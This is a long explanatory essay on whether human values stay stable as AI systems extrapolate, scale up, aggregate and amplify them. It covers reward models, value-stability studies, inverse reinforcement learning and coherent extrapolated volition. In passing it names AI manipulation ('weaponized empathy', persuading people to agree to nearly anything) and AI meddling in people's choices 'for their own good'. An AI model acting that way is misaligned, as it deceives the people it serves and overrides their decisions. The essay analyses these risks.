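# Stability of human values when AI systems extrapolate, scale up, aggregate and amplify them

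## What it means for values to stay stable

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Developers usually gather evidence of people's values from their choices, ratings or conversation, then train or instruct the system to act on it. But the system soon has to predict what people would say about cases they never considered, apply small judgements to large decisions, reconcile conflicting views, and keep acting in a world that its own actions have changed. At any of these steps, the values it acts on can move away from the ones people supplied.

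Values are stable in this sense if they change only in ways that the people concerned would accept as their own. People revise their opinions for good reasons, and a system that froze a town's wishes on the day of the survey would serve the town badly.

### Preferences, values and scores

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person shows by choosing or by saying so. A value is something the person treats as worth wanting, such as fairness, quiet or the safety of their children. Values explain particular preferences and also give people grounds to criticise them, as when someone who values her health regrets having preferred the lift to the stairs. A value carries over from one situation to the next, whereas a preference may hold only between two options on one afternoon. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) adopts the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition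 of values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance", which guide the life of a person or group.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it records that one option ranks above another but leaves out why. If a resident picks park plan A over plan B, we can't predict from that choice alone how she would choose between plans C and D. We would have a fair chance of predicting it if we also knew that she picked A for its level path because she uses a wheelchair.

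Elicitation means gathering evidence of people's values, and that evidence is always incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples better, but her purchases would look the same if her only aim were to buy exactly ten apples followed by exactly two oranges. Nobody believes the second reading, but the choices alone do not rule it out, so whoever interprets them has to make some assumptions about what people are like.

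Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, is a standard way of turning such evidence into something a machine can train on. As Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a judge picking answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r_A and r_B: P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the picks people actually made as probable as possible. The developers then train the main model to produce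 answers that score highly.

A reward model's score means nothing by itself, because adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. Lambert points out that the answer raters preferred only beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people value, and this one reflects whatever the raters happened to attend to in the sort of cases they saw. Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model, but they start from the same comparisons.

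### What alignment researchers mean by "values"

Much of the research literature does not distinguish preferences from values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, scored 94 papers on value alignment against thirteen questions. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in. Nine in ten still treated values as measurable. Most (91 per cent) named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow, and 53 per cent treated values as static.

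To get these figures, the team started from four highly cited papers, most of them about RLHF, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite those four, and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Because RLHF trains on preferences, a literature gathered this way will lean on them too, so the 82 per cent figure probably overstates the reliance on preferences in alignment research at large. Two team members read each paper. They agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined value, which is modest after allowing for chance. They agreed only 51 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as static or changing, so the 53 per cent figure deserves little weight.

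The main finding still looks sound, because a second team reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found the definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow", although their screening favoured papers that attempted a definition.

People can check whether a system still acts on the values it began with only if someone recorded what those values were. They also need to know whose values they were, so that they know whom to ask. Some researchers have been more careful about this. Smart and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which says the model was aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's own labellers and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

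### Four operations on a town's wishes

Suppose a town asks an AI system to run its parks according to residents' wishes. The town shows residents pairs of pictures and short descriptions, and they pick the ones they like. The system learns from these choices that they favour mown grass, tidy paths, quiet, and the old pond where children paddle.

Then a water test finds bacteria in the pond. No resident has seen the result, but the system infers that they would want the paddling stopped if they had. This is extrapolation, which means inferring what a person would want under conditions that do not hold now, such as having more knowledge or more time to reflect. The system could also extrapolate much further by trying to work out what residents would want after ten years of studying ecology, and the answer might include neither the pond nor the lawns.

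Scaling up means applying values expressed in small decisions to much larger ones. The residents answered questions about where to put a bench or a bandstand. The system now uses their answers to decide whether to sell one park and spend the money on three others. It once used their preference for quiet to position the bandstand, and it begins to use that same preference to decide whether the town should have playgrounds at all.

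The residents also disagree with each other. Dog owners want open fields, parents of toddlers want fences, and the football club wants floodlights that its neighbours oppose. Aggregation combines the values of many people into one ranking, score or policy. The system's rule for doing this determines who gets more of what they wanted, even if nobody chose it with that in mind.

Amplification is slower. Lawns came out slightly ahead of meadows in the first survey, so the system mows the meadows. People who liked the meadows stop visiting and eventually stop filling in the survey. Children grow up thinking that a park is a lawn. The next survey shows a stronger taste for lawns, and the system mows the meadows that are left. The system acted on one value, and people's responses strengthened and spread it.

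A real system would do several of these things at once. If it sold a park because of a survey about benches, it would be guessing what residents would want on reflection, applying their answers to a higher-stakes decision, and combining views that conflict. The sale would also change what the next generation of residents thinks a town needs.

### What can happen to the values

In the simplest case, the system preserves the residents' values by doing in a new situation what they would have done with the same values. It may also depart from what they asked for and still serve their values. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond. Closing the pond to paddlers is the same kind of correction, since the residents wanted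 their children to enjoy the water and were mistaken about what was in it.

As a working definition, drift is a change in the values the system acts on that the people concerned did not intend and would not endorse. The vanished meadows are a plausible example, though distinguishing drift from an honest change of taste requires separate criteria. In other cases, there is no single answer to drift from. A careful forecaster asked what the residents would want after ten years of learning about ecology might say that, depending on events, the town could fill with wildflower enthusiasts or could want more football pitches. Yudkowsky calls this spread, meaning that the extrapolation is unpredictable and several different outcomes are likely.

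Over-extension means applying a learned value to cases its holders never meant it to cover. Suppose the system has learned that residents like tidy paths, and it clears away as litter the flowers and candles that mourners left on a path after a fatal accident. In the survey, residents always rejected pictures with litter, but no picture showed a memorial. The system read the survey correctly, and the residents' values did not change. *The Specification Trap (2025)* argues that no fixed statement of values can avoid this problem, because the system's own operation keeps creating situations that nobody had in mind. One of its examples is the distinction between human and machine authorship, which became a live ethical question once millions of people used AI to write. The town could face the same difficulty, since its residents value having a say in the parks but have never had to decide whether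 a letter written by someone's AI assistant counts as one.

Lock-in is a state in which one set of values or beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to change. Any of the other results can become locked in, including good ones. For example, the system might identify exactly what the residents want now and sell the spare land accordingly. Their children may want something else, but the land will already have been sold.

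### Recognisability as a test

To help sort these results, we can ask whether the people who supplied the values would accept each result once someone had explained it to them. They could accept a result without being pleased with it. A parent who loses the argument over fences can still recognise the plan as a fair reading of what the town wanted, including her own wishes.

The test draws on what Yudkowsky calls distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree. At medium distance, they would first need extended education and argument, and at long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought only short distance was legitimate when one human being helps another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Closing the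 pond passes easily, because the town can put the water test on a noticeboard. The plan that residents would supposedly favour after a decade of studying ecology does not pass in the same way. That may not make the plan wrong, but the residents have only the system's prediction that they would favour it.

Yun and colleagues tried something close to this with twenty people, who exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month and then spent two hours examining the picture of their values that an AI system had built from the chats. They could compare it with their own answers to a standard questionnaire. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras (2026)* reports a moderate correlation of about 0.58 between inferred and self-reported values, with 63.6 per cent of the predictions within one point on the rating scale. The system tended to overrate how much participants valued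 self-direction and underrate how much they valued tradition. Thirteen of the twenty left convinced that AI can understand human values.

The sample was only twenty people, and they judged a description of their values and some imitated replies, not a decision that would bind them. The study also exposes a weakness in the test, which is that the AI's account can change the people judging it. Sometimes the change is a correction, as when one participant discovered that she had misread questionnaire items the AI had interpreted correctly. But *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* reports that the AI's account also altered how participants saw themselves, and Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an agent appears understanding in order to mislead. A persuasive enough system could get people to agree to nearly anything, so their acceptance is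 evidence only if the explanation is honest and they can still say no.

### Why the question grows with the power of the system

If a system controls one flowerbed and misjudges what the town likes, it plants the wrong flowers, somebody complains, and the town replaces them. McKinlay and colleagues quote a summary by Vamplew and co-authors of why mistakes do not stay this easy to fix: greater intellectual capacity, a wider range of possible actions and a broader field of use each make a system's behaviour harder to keep aligned and the side-effects of a failure larger. A system that runs the parks of five hundred towns will meet far more situations that no survey covered. It also influences the people who would otherwise correct it. The complaint about the flowerbed works because the residents' taste in flowers does not depend on the system that plants them, but a system with enough reach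 will shape that taste over the years.

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky considered the extreme case, a superintelligent AI acting for everyone. He proposed that it should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had reflected further. He saw that the people in this extrapolation might be very different from anyone alive. He imagined Fred, a hunter-gatherer who learns enough to design an AI and gives up many of his people's beliefs along the way, and asked whether the present Fred would recognise any of the Freds he might become. As a precaution, he proposed that when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should not guess but should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

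## How stable people's values are to begin with

If the town ran its park survey twice, a month apart and with no AI system involved, some residents would answer differently the second time. A few would have changed their minds, while others would have had no opinion about bandstands until they were asked. Anyone who claims that an AI system has shifted people's values has to allow for this ordinary variation. The psychological evidence on it seems to conflict. Small changes to a question change people's answers in experiments on single choices, but people's broad values stay fairly steady in studies that follow them for years.

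### Preferences formed during questioning

Many people who have to choose between bets like a 90% chance of winning £4 and a 10% chance of winning £40 take the likely small win. When asked to price each bet, many of the same people put a higher price on the unlikely large win. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic made this pattern, called preference reversal, well known. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, whereas naming a price draws attention to the money. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take such results as evidence that people often form a preference while answering, instead of looking it up in a stored ranking.

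When collecting training data, one developer might ask raters to choose between two answers, while another asks the same raters to score each answer separately. The developers could end up with different rankings, and neither could show that its ranking was the raters' real one.

The prices people name directly are no more stable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Participants first considered whether they would pay that number in dollars, then gave their highest price, and those with higher numbers tended to offer more. The digits mostly didn't change how people ranked the goods, though. People with high and low numbers alike priced a better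 bottle of wine above a worse one, so they were not answering at random.

In choice-blindness experiments, a participant picks the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter uses sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Many participants don't notice the switch and go on to explain why they chose the face they had rejected. A system that asks people for their reasons as well as their choices gets more information, but some of those reasons will be ones people came up with after choosing.

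Wording has similar effects. Kanwal and Tran describe Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when it is described by its survival rate than by its death rate, even though the probabilities are the same. The order of survey questions also affects people's answers, and stated valuations often vary too little with the size of what is at stake.

People can still have settled preferences. Experimenters picked unfamiliar bets and goods without an obvious price because they expected the effects to appear there. Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice changes what people like mainly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. A parent's wish to keep her toddler away from traffic is strong and certain, so rearranging a questionnaire is unlikely to reverse it. But her preference between two park benches might well depend on which picture she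 saw first.

### Values that last for years

Most long-running studies of values use questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into ten types and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and security, tend to lead to the same decisions. Values on opposite sides conflict, so an employee whose boss asks her to do something objectionable can act on conformity or self-direction, but not both. In one of the questionnaires, respondents read a description of a person, such as someone who thinks everybody should have equal opportunities, and say how much that person is like them.

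Researchers give the same people the same questionnaire twice and calculate the correlation between their two scores for each value. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that when Anna cares more about achievement than Ben does in the first survey, there is about a 70 per cent chance that she still does in the second. At 0.9, the chance is about 86 per cent.

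*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues) followed four groups for periods of three months to two years. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) followed one group for eight years.

| People | Number | Time between surveys | Correlations for the ten values | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School pupils in Germany and neighbouring countries | 811 | 9 months | 0.58 to 0.68 | Bardi and colleagues |
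| Two groups of British university students | 129 and 119 | 1 year and 3 months | 0.48 to 0.76 | Bardi and colleagues |
| Australian adults aged 18 to 67 | 135 | about 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58 | Bardi and colleagues |
| Young adults aged 20 to 28 | 270 | 4 years, then another 4 | average 0.69, then 0.77 | Vecchione and colleagues |

It would be odd if Australian adults really changed more in two years than people in their twenties did in four. The Australian study used a different instrument, which asked people to pick the most and least important values from short lists. Bardi and colleagues name this as one possible reason for the low figures, along with the sample, the longer gap and events in people's lives. Published figures vary even over short gaps. Bardi and colleagues cite correlations of around 0.90 over a month, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the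 value development of Dutch adults*, cite an average of 0.75 over six weeks.

Part of the apparent instability comes from the questionnaires. People don't always give matching answers to two questions meant to measure the same value, and this noise lowers the correlation over time even when their values have not changed. The usual correction divides the correlation by the reliability of the scale, so a measured 0.6 on a scale with a reliability of 0.75 would imply an underlying correlation of 0.8. In the study of school pupils, reliabilities ran from 0.47 for tradition to 0.79 for achievement, so the raw figures probably understate how stable the pupils' values were.

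The largest of the studies that tested whether people keep their rank relative to one another on a value followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) called the participants' value priorities "highly stable", except that among women, the stability of tradition and security values peaked at age 50 and then declined. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe the stability in the same study as moderate. Researchers have no agreed threshold for calling a value stable.

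Correlations of this kind also miss changes that everyone shares equally. If every resident of the town came to care less about tradition by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would still be 1. Average values do shift. Over a single school year, the pupils Bardi and colleagues surveyed came to put less weight on caring for others and more on power and achievement. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed answers from 10,860 Dutch adults between 2008 and 2019 and found that people's values kept changing into late adulthood, with larger changes among the young. Bardi and colleagues also cite a study of a temporary shift, in which the importance people placed on security rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then returned to its earlier level.

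The causes of the lasting changes are less clear. The Australian adults who had been through more upheaval, such as bereavement, changed their values more, but the correlation was only 0.25. Together, age and life events accounted for about 8 per cent of the differences between people in how much they changed. The direction of change was more orderly. In all four groups, when one value gained importance, its neighbours on the circle tended to gain a little and its opposites tended to lose. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring in three of the studies, which measures each value against the person's own average, so a rise in one value must show up as a fall elsewhere, though not necessarily on the opposite side of the circle.

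An AI system serving one person needs to know whether that person's priorities keep the same order over time. Vecchione and colleagues compared each respondent's ranking of the ten values with their ranking four years later, over two intervals. For three-quarters of respondents, the correlation was above 0.45 in the first interval and above 0.61 in the second, while the remaining quarter's priorities changed considerably. Some of this stability comes from priorities that nearly everyone shares, since most people rank kindness above power at any age. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2026) reports an average stability of 0.66 for teenagers' whole rankings, but only 0.45 for the part of each ranking that differed from the average teenager's. A system could therefore predict a person's values fairly well for years while knowing little about what distinguishes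 them from other people.

### How both findings can be true

The experiments and the long-running studies measure different things. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having layers: passing wants, practical goals, a sense of who one is, and abstract values. A questionnaire about equality or security measures abstract values, and it averages answers to several items, which partly cancels out the quirks of any single question. An experiment on bets records only one answer about one specific thing.

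People's values can stay the same while the preferences they build from them vary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a question can change the answer by changing which value comes to mind. Suppose a resident cares about quiet and also about children having somewhere to play. If asked whether the new playground should be further from the houses, she thinks of the noise and says yes. If asked whether children should have to cross a road to reach it, she says no, though both questions concern the same site. Her values didn't change, but she had never needed to work out how much quiet she would give up to spare children the crossing.

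Question wording probably also explains part of the gap. The long-running studies usually ask people the same questions each time. If the wording pushes respondents towards a certain answer, it pushes them the same way in both years, and the result looks like stability. The experiments get their effects by changing the wording. So a correlation of 0.7 over four years is good evidence that people will answer that questionnaire in much the same way again, but weaker evidence that they would rank their values in the same order if the questions were worded differently.

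People's broad values are more stable than their particular preferences, but they are less useful to a system that runs parks. Almost every resident values security, but the system can't infer from this whether to fence the pond. It could decide based on residents' preferences about the fence, but these change depending on how the question is asked.

### The same choices from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a person's values, however much of it a system sees. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that aims to infer people's goals from what they do rather than from their answers to questions.

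One model splits a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each thing she might do a number according to how much she values it. The planner, p, turns those values into actions and contains all her reasoning, including its mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function produces her behaviour, written p(R). An AI system observes only the behaviour and has to guess both parts.

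Consider a resident who walks home every day by the quiet path and never by the busy one. Here are two accounts of her:

- She values the quiet path at +1 and the busy path at −1, and she chooses whatever she values most.
- She values the quiet path at −1 and the busy path at +1, and she reasons so badly that she always chooses whatever she values least.

Both accounts predict that she will take the quiet path every day. Such a pair of accounts can be constructed for any person, because reversing the sign of both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. A third account also fits: she doesn't care about either path and walks the quiet one out of habit. A system that adopted the second account would send her down the busy path to correct what it classed as a mistake.

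More observation can't settle which account is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the system already knew what the person would do in every possible situation, and it still couldn't decide between the accounts. An essay on the result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this to having two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. A physicist can use either theory without loss, but the choice matters for a system that acts for someone, because the two accounts lead to opposite actions. Whatever the system does, the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some set of values that fits the person's behaviour.

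Scientists usually choose between rival theories of this kind by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce each account, and found that it doesn't help. The reversed account needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as short as the sensible one. They also conjectured that the sensible account is longer than some absurd ones, because it has to include many facts about human biases, such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This second claim is less certain. Human behaviour comes from a complicated brain, and a sensible split into values and mistakes might turn out to be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the reversed account would be almost as short, so simplicity would be a poor reason to choose the sensible one when someone's welfare depends on the choice.

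### What modest assumptions can settle

People often make these judgements about each other, and they often agree. Nobody who watched the resident would think she wanted the busy path. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about what others value and how they reason, and that a system would need these assumptions built in because it cannot learn them from observation.

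A very weak assumption rules out the reversed account. Most work in the field assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write the chance of a choice as proportional to exp(β × U), where U is how good the person expects the choice to be and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. The perverse resident would need a negative β, but β cannot be negative in this model. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers who train reward models with that formula already make this assumption.

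But the formula treats mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a man means to walk in the park every evening but nearly always watches television instead. A system that assumes noisy rationality would infer that he prefers television, and each further evening of television would strengthen that inference. Some researchers have therefore given their models a list of known biases, such as overweighting immediate rewards, and inferred people's biases and preferences together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any such list may omit an important bias, and that a system that learns the biases itself faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

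They favour a different constraint, resource rationality, which assumes that people make reasonably good use of limited time, memory and attention. It allows for errors caused by shortcuts, such as planning only a few steps ahead. It makes the perverse resident implausible, because working out the worst route every day takes as much thought as working out the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this approach extremely difficult to carry out in practice, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

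Resource rationality rules out the wildest possibilities, but people can still disagree about which of a person's habits are mistakes. Almost anyone would call it a mistake to be influenced by a social security number. A strong dislike of losses is harder to classify, since it could be a bias or something the person cares about. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle in which many people's choices between gambles break a standard rule of decision theory. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So the assumptions a system would use to separate people's values from their errors can vary between people, and with how someone presents the case.

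### Disagreement among raters

Raters who compare answers from language models disagree with each other, and the same rater may judge a pair differently on another day. The Bradley–Terry model represents both kinds of variation as a small gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of 1 gives answer A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, so two independent judges will agree about 61 per cent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A gap of 2 raises this to about 79 per cent. The model therefore predicts agreement well below 100 per cent whenever two answers have close scores, so such agreement does not show that the model has failed.

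The same figure can come from very different groups of people. In one group, every rater might be torn and pick A on 73 per cent of occasions. In another, 73 per cent of the raters might firmly prefer A and the other 27 per cent firmly prefer B. Two raters drawn at random will agree 61 per cent of the time in either group, and a reward model will learn the same scores from both. But the first group has weak preferences that might form differently under another question, while the second has a real conflict that better questions won't remove.

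Unlike the puzzle of the quiet path, this one can be solved with more evidence, which developers can get by showing the same pair to the same rater twice. Raters in the first group will match their own earlier answer only 61 per cent of the time, while those in the second will match it every time. The timing matters, because a rater who sees the pair again after a minute may just remember her first answer. She may also have become surer of an answer that began as a guess, since choosing an option can make people like it more.

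## Extrapolating what a person would want

Asking a rater the same question twice can show how firmly she holds an opinion, but not whether the opinion rests on a mistake. A resident who wrongly believes the town pond is clean will ask for paddling to continue however often the town surveys her. To serve her well, an AI system has to work out what she would say if she knew about the bacteria in it, and then act on a wish she has never expressed.

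### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky uses the word "decision" for what Fred asks for, which is box A, and "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along, because the diamond is in it. He gives four ways of saying what is wrong with handing over box A:

- Fred will be disappointed when he opens it.
- Fred will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B, whereas he would have no regrets about choosing B.
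- Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and asked for A only because he guessed wrong.
- Fred would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

All four are true in the story, but some can be true without the others. Suppose box A holds a piece of glass that Fred will never be able to tell from a diamond. He will be delighted with it and never regret his choice, yet he won't have what he wanted. A system that aimed only at Fred's satisfaction could give him the glass, while one that extrapolated his wish would give him box B.

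A comment on a 2013 essay by the pseudonymous forum contributor crazy88 and a co-author describes how a machine might work out what a person would want. The system builds a model that predicts the person's decisions, separates their values from their beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the decision again. Suppose Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He values the diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0, and is 80 per cent sure that the diamond is in box A. Box A is then worth 0.8 to him and box B 0.2, so he asks for A. If the system keeps his values but puts the chance that the diamond is in A at 1 per cent, A is worth 0.01 and B is worth 0.99, so the model chooses B.

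Separating values from beliefs is the hard step, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means the system needs built-in assumptions to do it. Almost everyone would make the same assumptions about a man and a diamond, but they would disagree more about a resident who says that children belong in ponds. She might be stating a belief about children's health or something she values for its own sake.

Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. Yudkowsky's options include telling Fred to ask for box B, opening both boxes, quietly moving the diamond into box A, and letting Fred make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Opening the boxes lets Fred make the decision himself, whereas he would never learn that he was wrong if the helper moved the diamond.

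### Ideal advisers

Subjectivists about well-being hold that a thing is good for someone because she has the right sort of desire for it. Her actual desires are a poor candidate because they can be uninformed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, though they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Someone else might have no wish to eat pineapple but love it on first tasting it. Many subjectivists therefore adopted full-information theories, on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and what each option would be like. Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who proposed judging between two options by asking people fully acquainted with both. He names Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the many who developed it.

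The simplest version equates a person's good with what she would want for herself if she were fully informed, which can give odd results. In an example from crazy88 and a co-author, a woman who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and so has no wish to look it up. Railton's theory avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. A person's good is what the adviser would want the ordinary person to want, given her actual situation, and the adviser would tell the woman to check the times.

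Philosophers also disagree about how much to improve the person. Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, required only that she have no false beliefs. David Lewis required that she be able to imagine the options with complete accuracy. Railton's adviser has full and vivid information and makes no errors of reasoning. Williams would correct the resident's belief that the water in her pond is clean. Lewis would also have her picture accurately what a summer without paddling would be like. The more a theory improves the person, the harder it is to check its conclusions by talking to her.

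*On the limits of idealized values* gives these views a general form: something is valuable relative to a person if, only if, and because she would favour it after some procedure of idealisation. "Because" means that the fact that she would favour it makes it valuable, and is not merely a sign that it is.

### What coherent extrapolated volition adds

Yudkowsky applied the idea to everyone at once. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what humankind would wish for under four conditions.

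The first condition is that people "knew more", as when Fred learns where the diamond is. The second is that they "thought faster", which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought prefer a neat method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

The extrapolated people would also be more like the people they wished they were. People have some desires they would rather not have, and Yudkowsky didn't think an AI should act on a desire that someone hopes to outgrow. Finally, the extrapolated people would have "grown up farther together". People form their views by talking and arguing, so a prediction of how someone would develop alone would be a poor guide. The system could leave out influences that people judge worthless, such as a search for the most appealing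 trash television.

Further clauses cover how to combine different people's wishes and how to extrapolate them, which should be done the way people would want. For example, before counting one of Fred's desires, the system checks whether Fred wants it to count.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article, reduces the extrapolation of an individual to three changes: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and better self-knowledge with some added self-control. Its example is a person who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodwill. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would see how much of the campaign came from bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. The list has no separate condition about growing up together.

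### Spread, muddle and distance

Some extrapolations are much safer to act on than others, so Yudkowsky proposed three quantities for comparing them. He called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is how unpredictable a person's wants are. There is no spread if someone will certainly want a banana tomorrow, but there is some if the chance is 30 per cent. The uncertainty may come from real randomness, from facts the system doesn't know, or from calculations too long to carry out.

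Muddle is self-contradiction. A muddled person might, for example, not want a banana if he got one, but complain indignantly if he didn't. More information about the future won't help the system resolve this, because it can already predict both reactions.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and also how firm the steps leading to that wish were. The scale starts at the person's actual decision, which Yudkowsky calls "ground zero", and runs through short and medium distance to wishes the person couldn't comprehend.

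Fred's choice of box is a short-distance case with almost no spread, since he would predictably choose box B if he knew the diamond was there. It could still involve muddle if Fred refused to consider that the diamond is in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and yet was bewildered and angry to find box A empty.

Now suppose Fred decides to kill a man called Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagines a system that inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The system predicts that he will stop believing in celestial beings but that his wish to be free of hatred will deepen over the years. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky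 concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve, and he classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation. Its spread is fairly low because the predictions all support the same conclusion. Fred is muddled because his plan contradicts his own moral belief.

A different designer could remove the contradiction by deleting the moral belief and keeping the hatred. Yudkowsky keeps the belief because Fred wants to lose the hatred and doesn't want to lose the belief. This works because Yudkowsky wrote Fred with a clear preference. Real people often endorse a resentment on some days and regret it on others, and Arbital describes the question of which parts of a person should control the rest as open.

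In a long-distance case, the system extrapolates how Fred, a hunter-gatherer, would write the code of a safe superintelligent AI. Fred would first need years of teaching, new skills, answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. The spread is very large, since Freds who went through slightly different events would probably write different AIs. But some of Fred's present wishes still apply directly. He wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. A system can therefore predict some of what a person would reject long before it can predict what he would choose.

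Distance also depends on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely edited their own minds, they would think of Fred's regret about Steve much as they think of his regret about the box, and call both short-distance. His rule that one human helper should stay at short distance also depends on circumstances, because he thought people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling in others' lives "for their own good". A machine might predict better, but that alone wouldn't make it less inclined to meddle.

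### Comparing incompatible lives

Full-information theories assume that an adviser could know what every option would be like. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no such adviser is possible. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, contrasts choosing between lives with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't change the eater's tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which capacities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so readily that she had no standpoint of her own from which to prefer one.

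Rosati also argued that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. For example, an adviser needs empathy to understand how a woman's bluntness hurts her friends. If the woman lacks empathy, the advice may mean no more to her than a chocolate lover's order means to someone who hates chocolate.

David Sobel published related objections in 1994, which crazy88 and the co-author summarise. A person's outlook changes over time, so she has many ideal advisers, and they may disagree. An adviser could try to learn about every life by living them one after another, forgetting each before starting the next and recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. The adviser also couldn't know what each of someone's possible first kisses would be like, because after the first few she could no longer experience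 a kiss as a person who had never been kissed. An adviser accustomed to perfection might also conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

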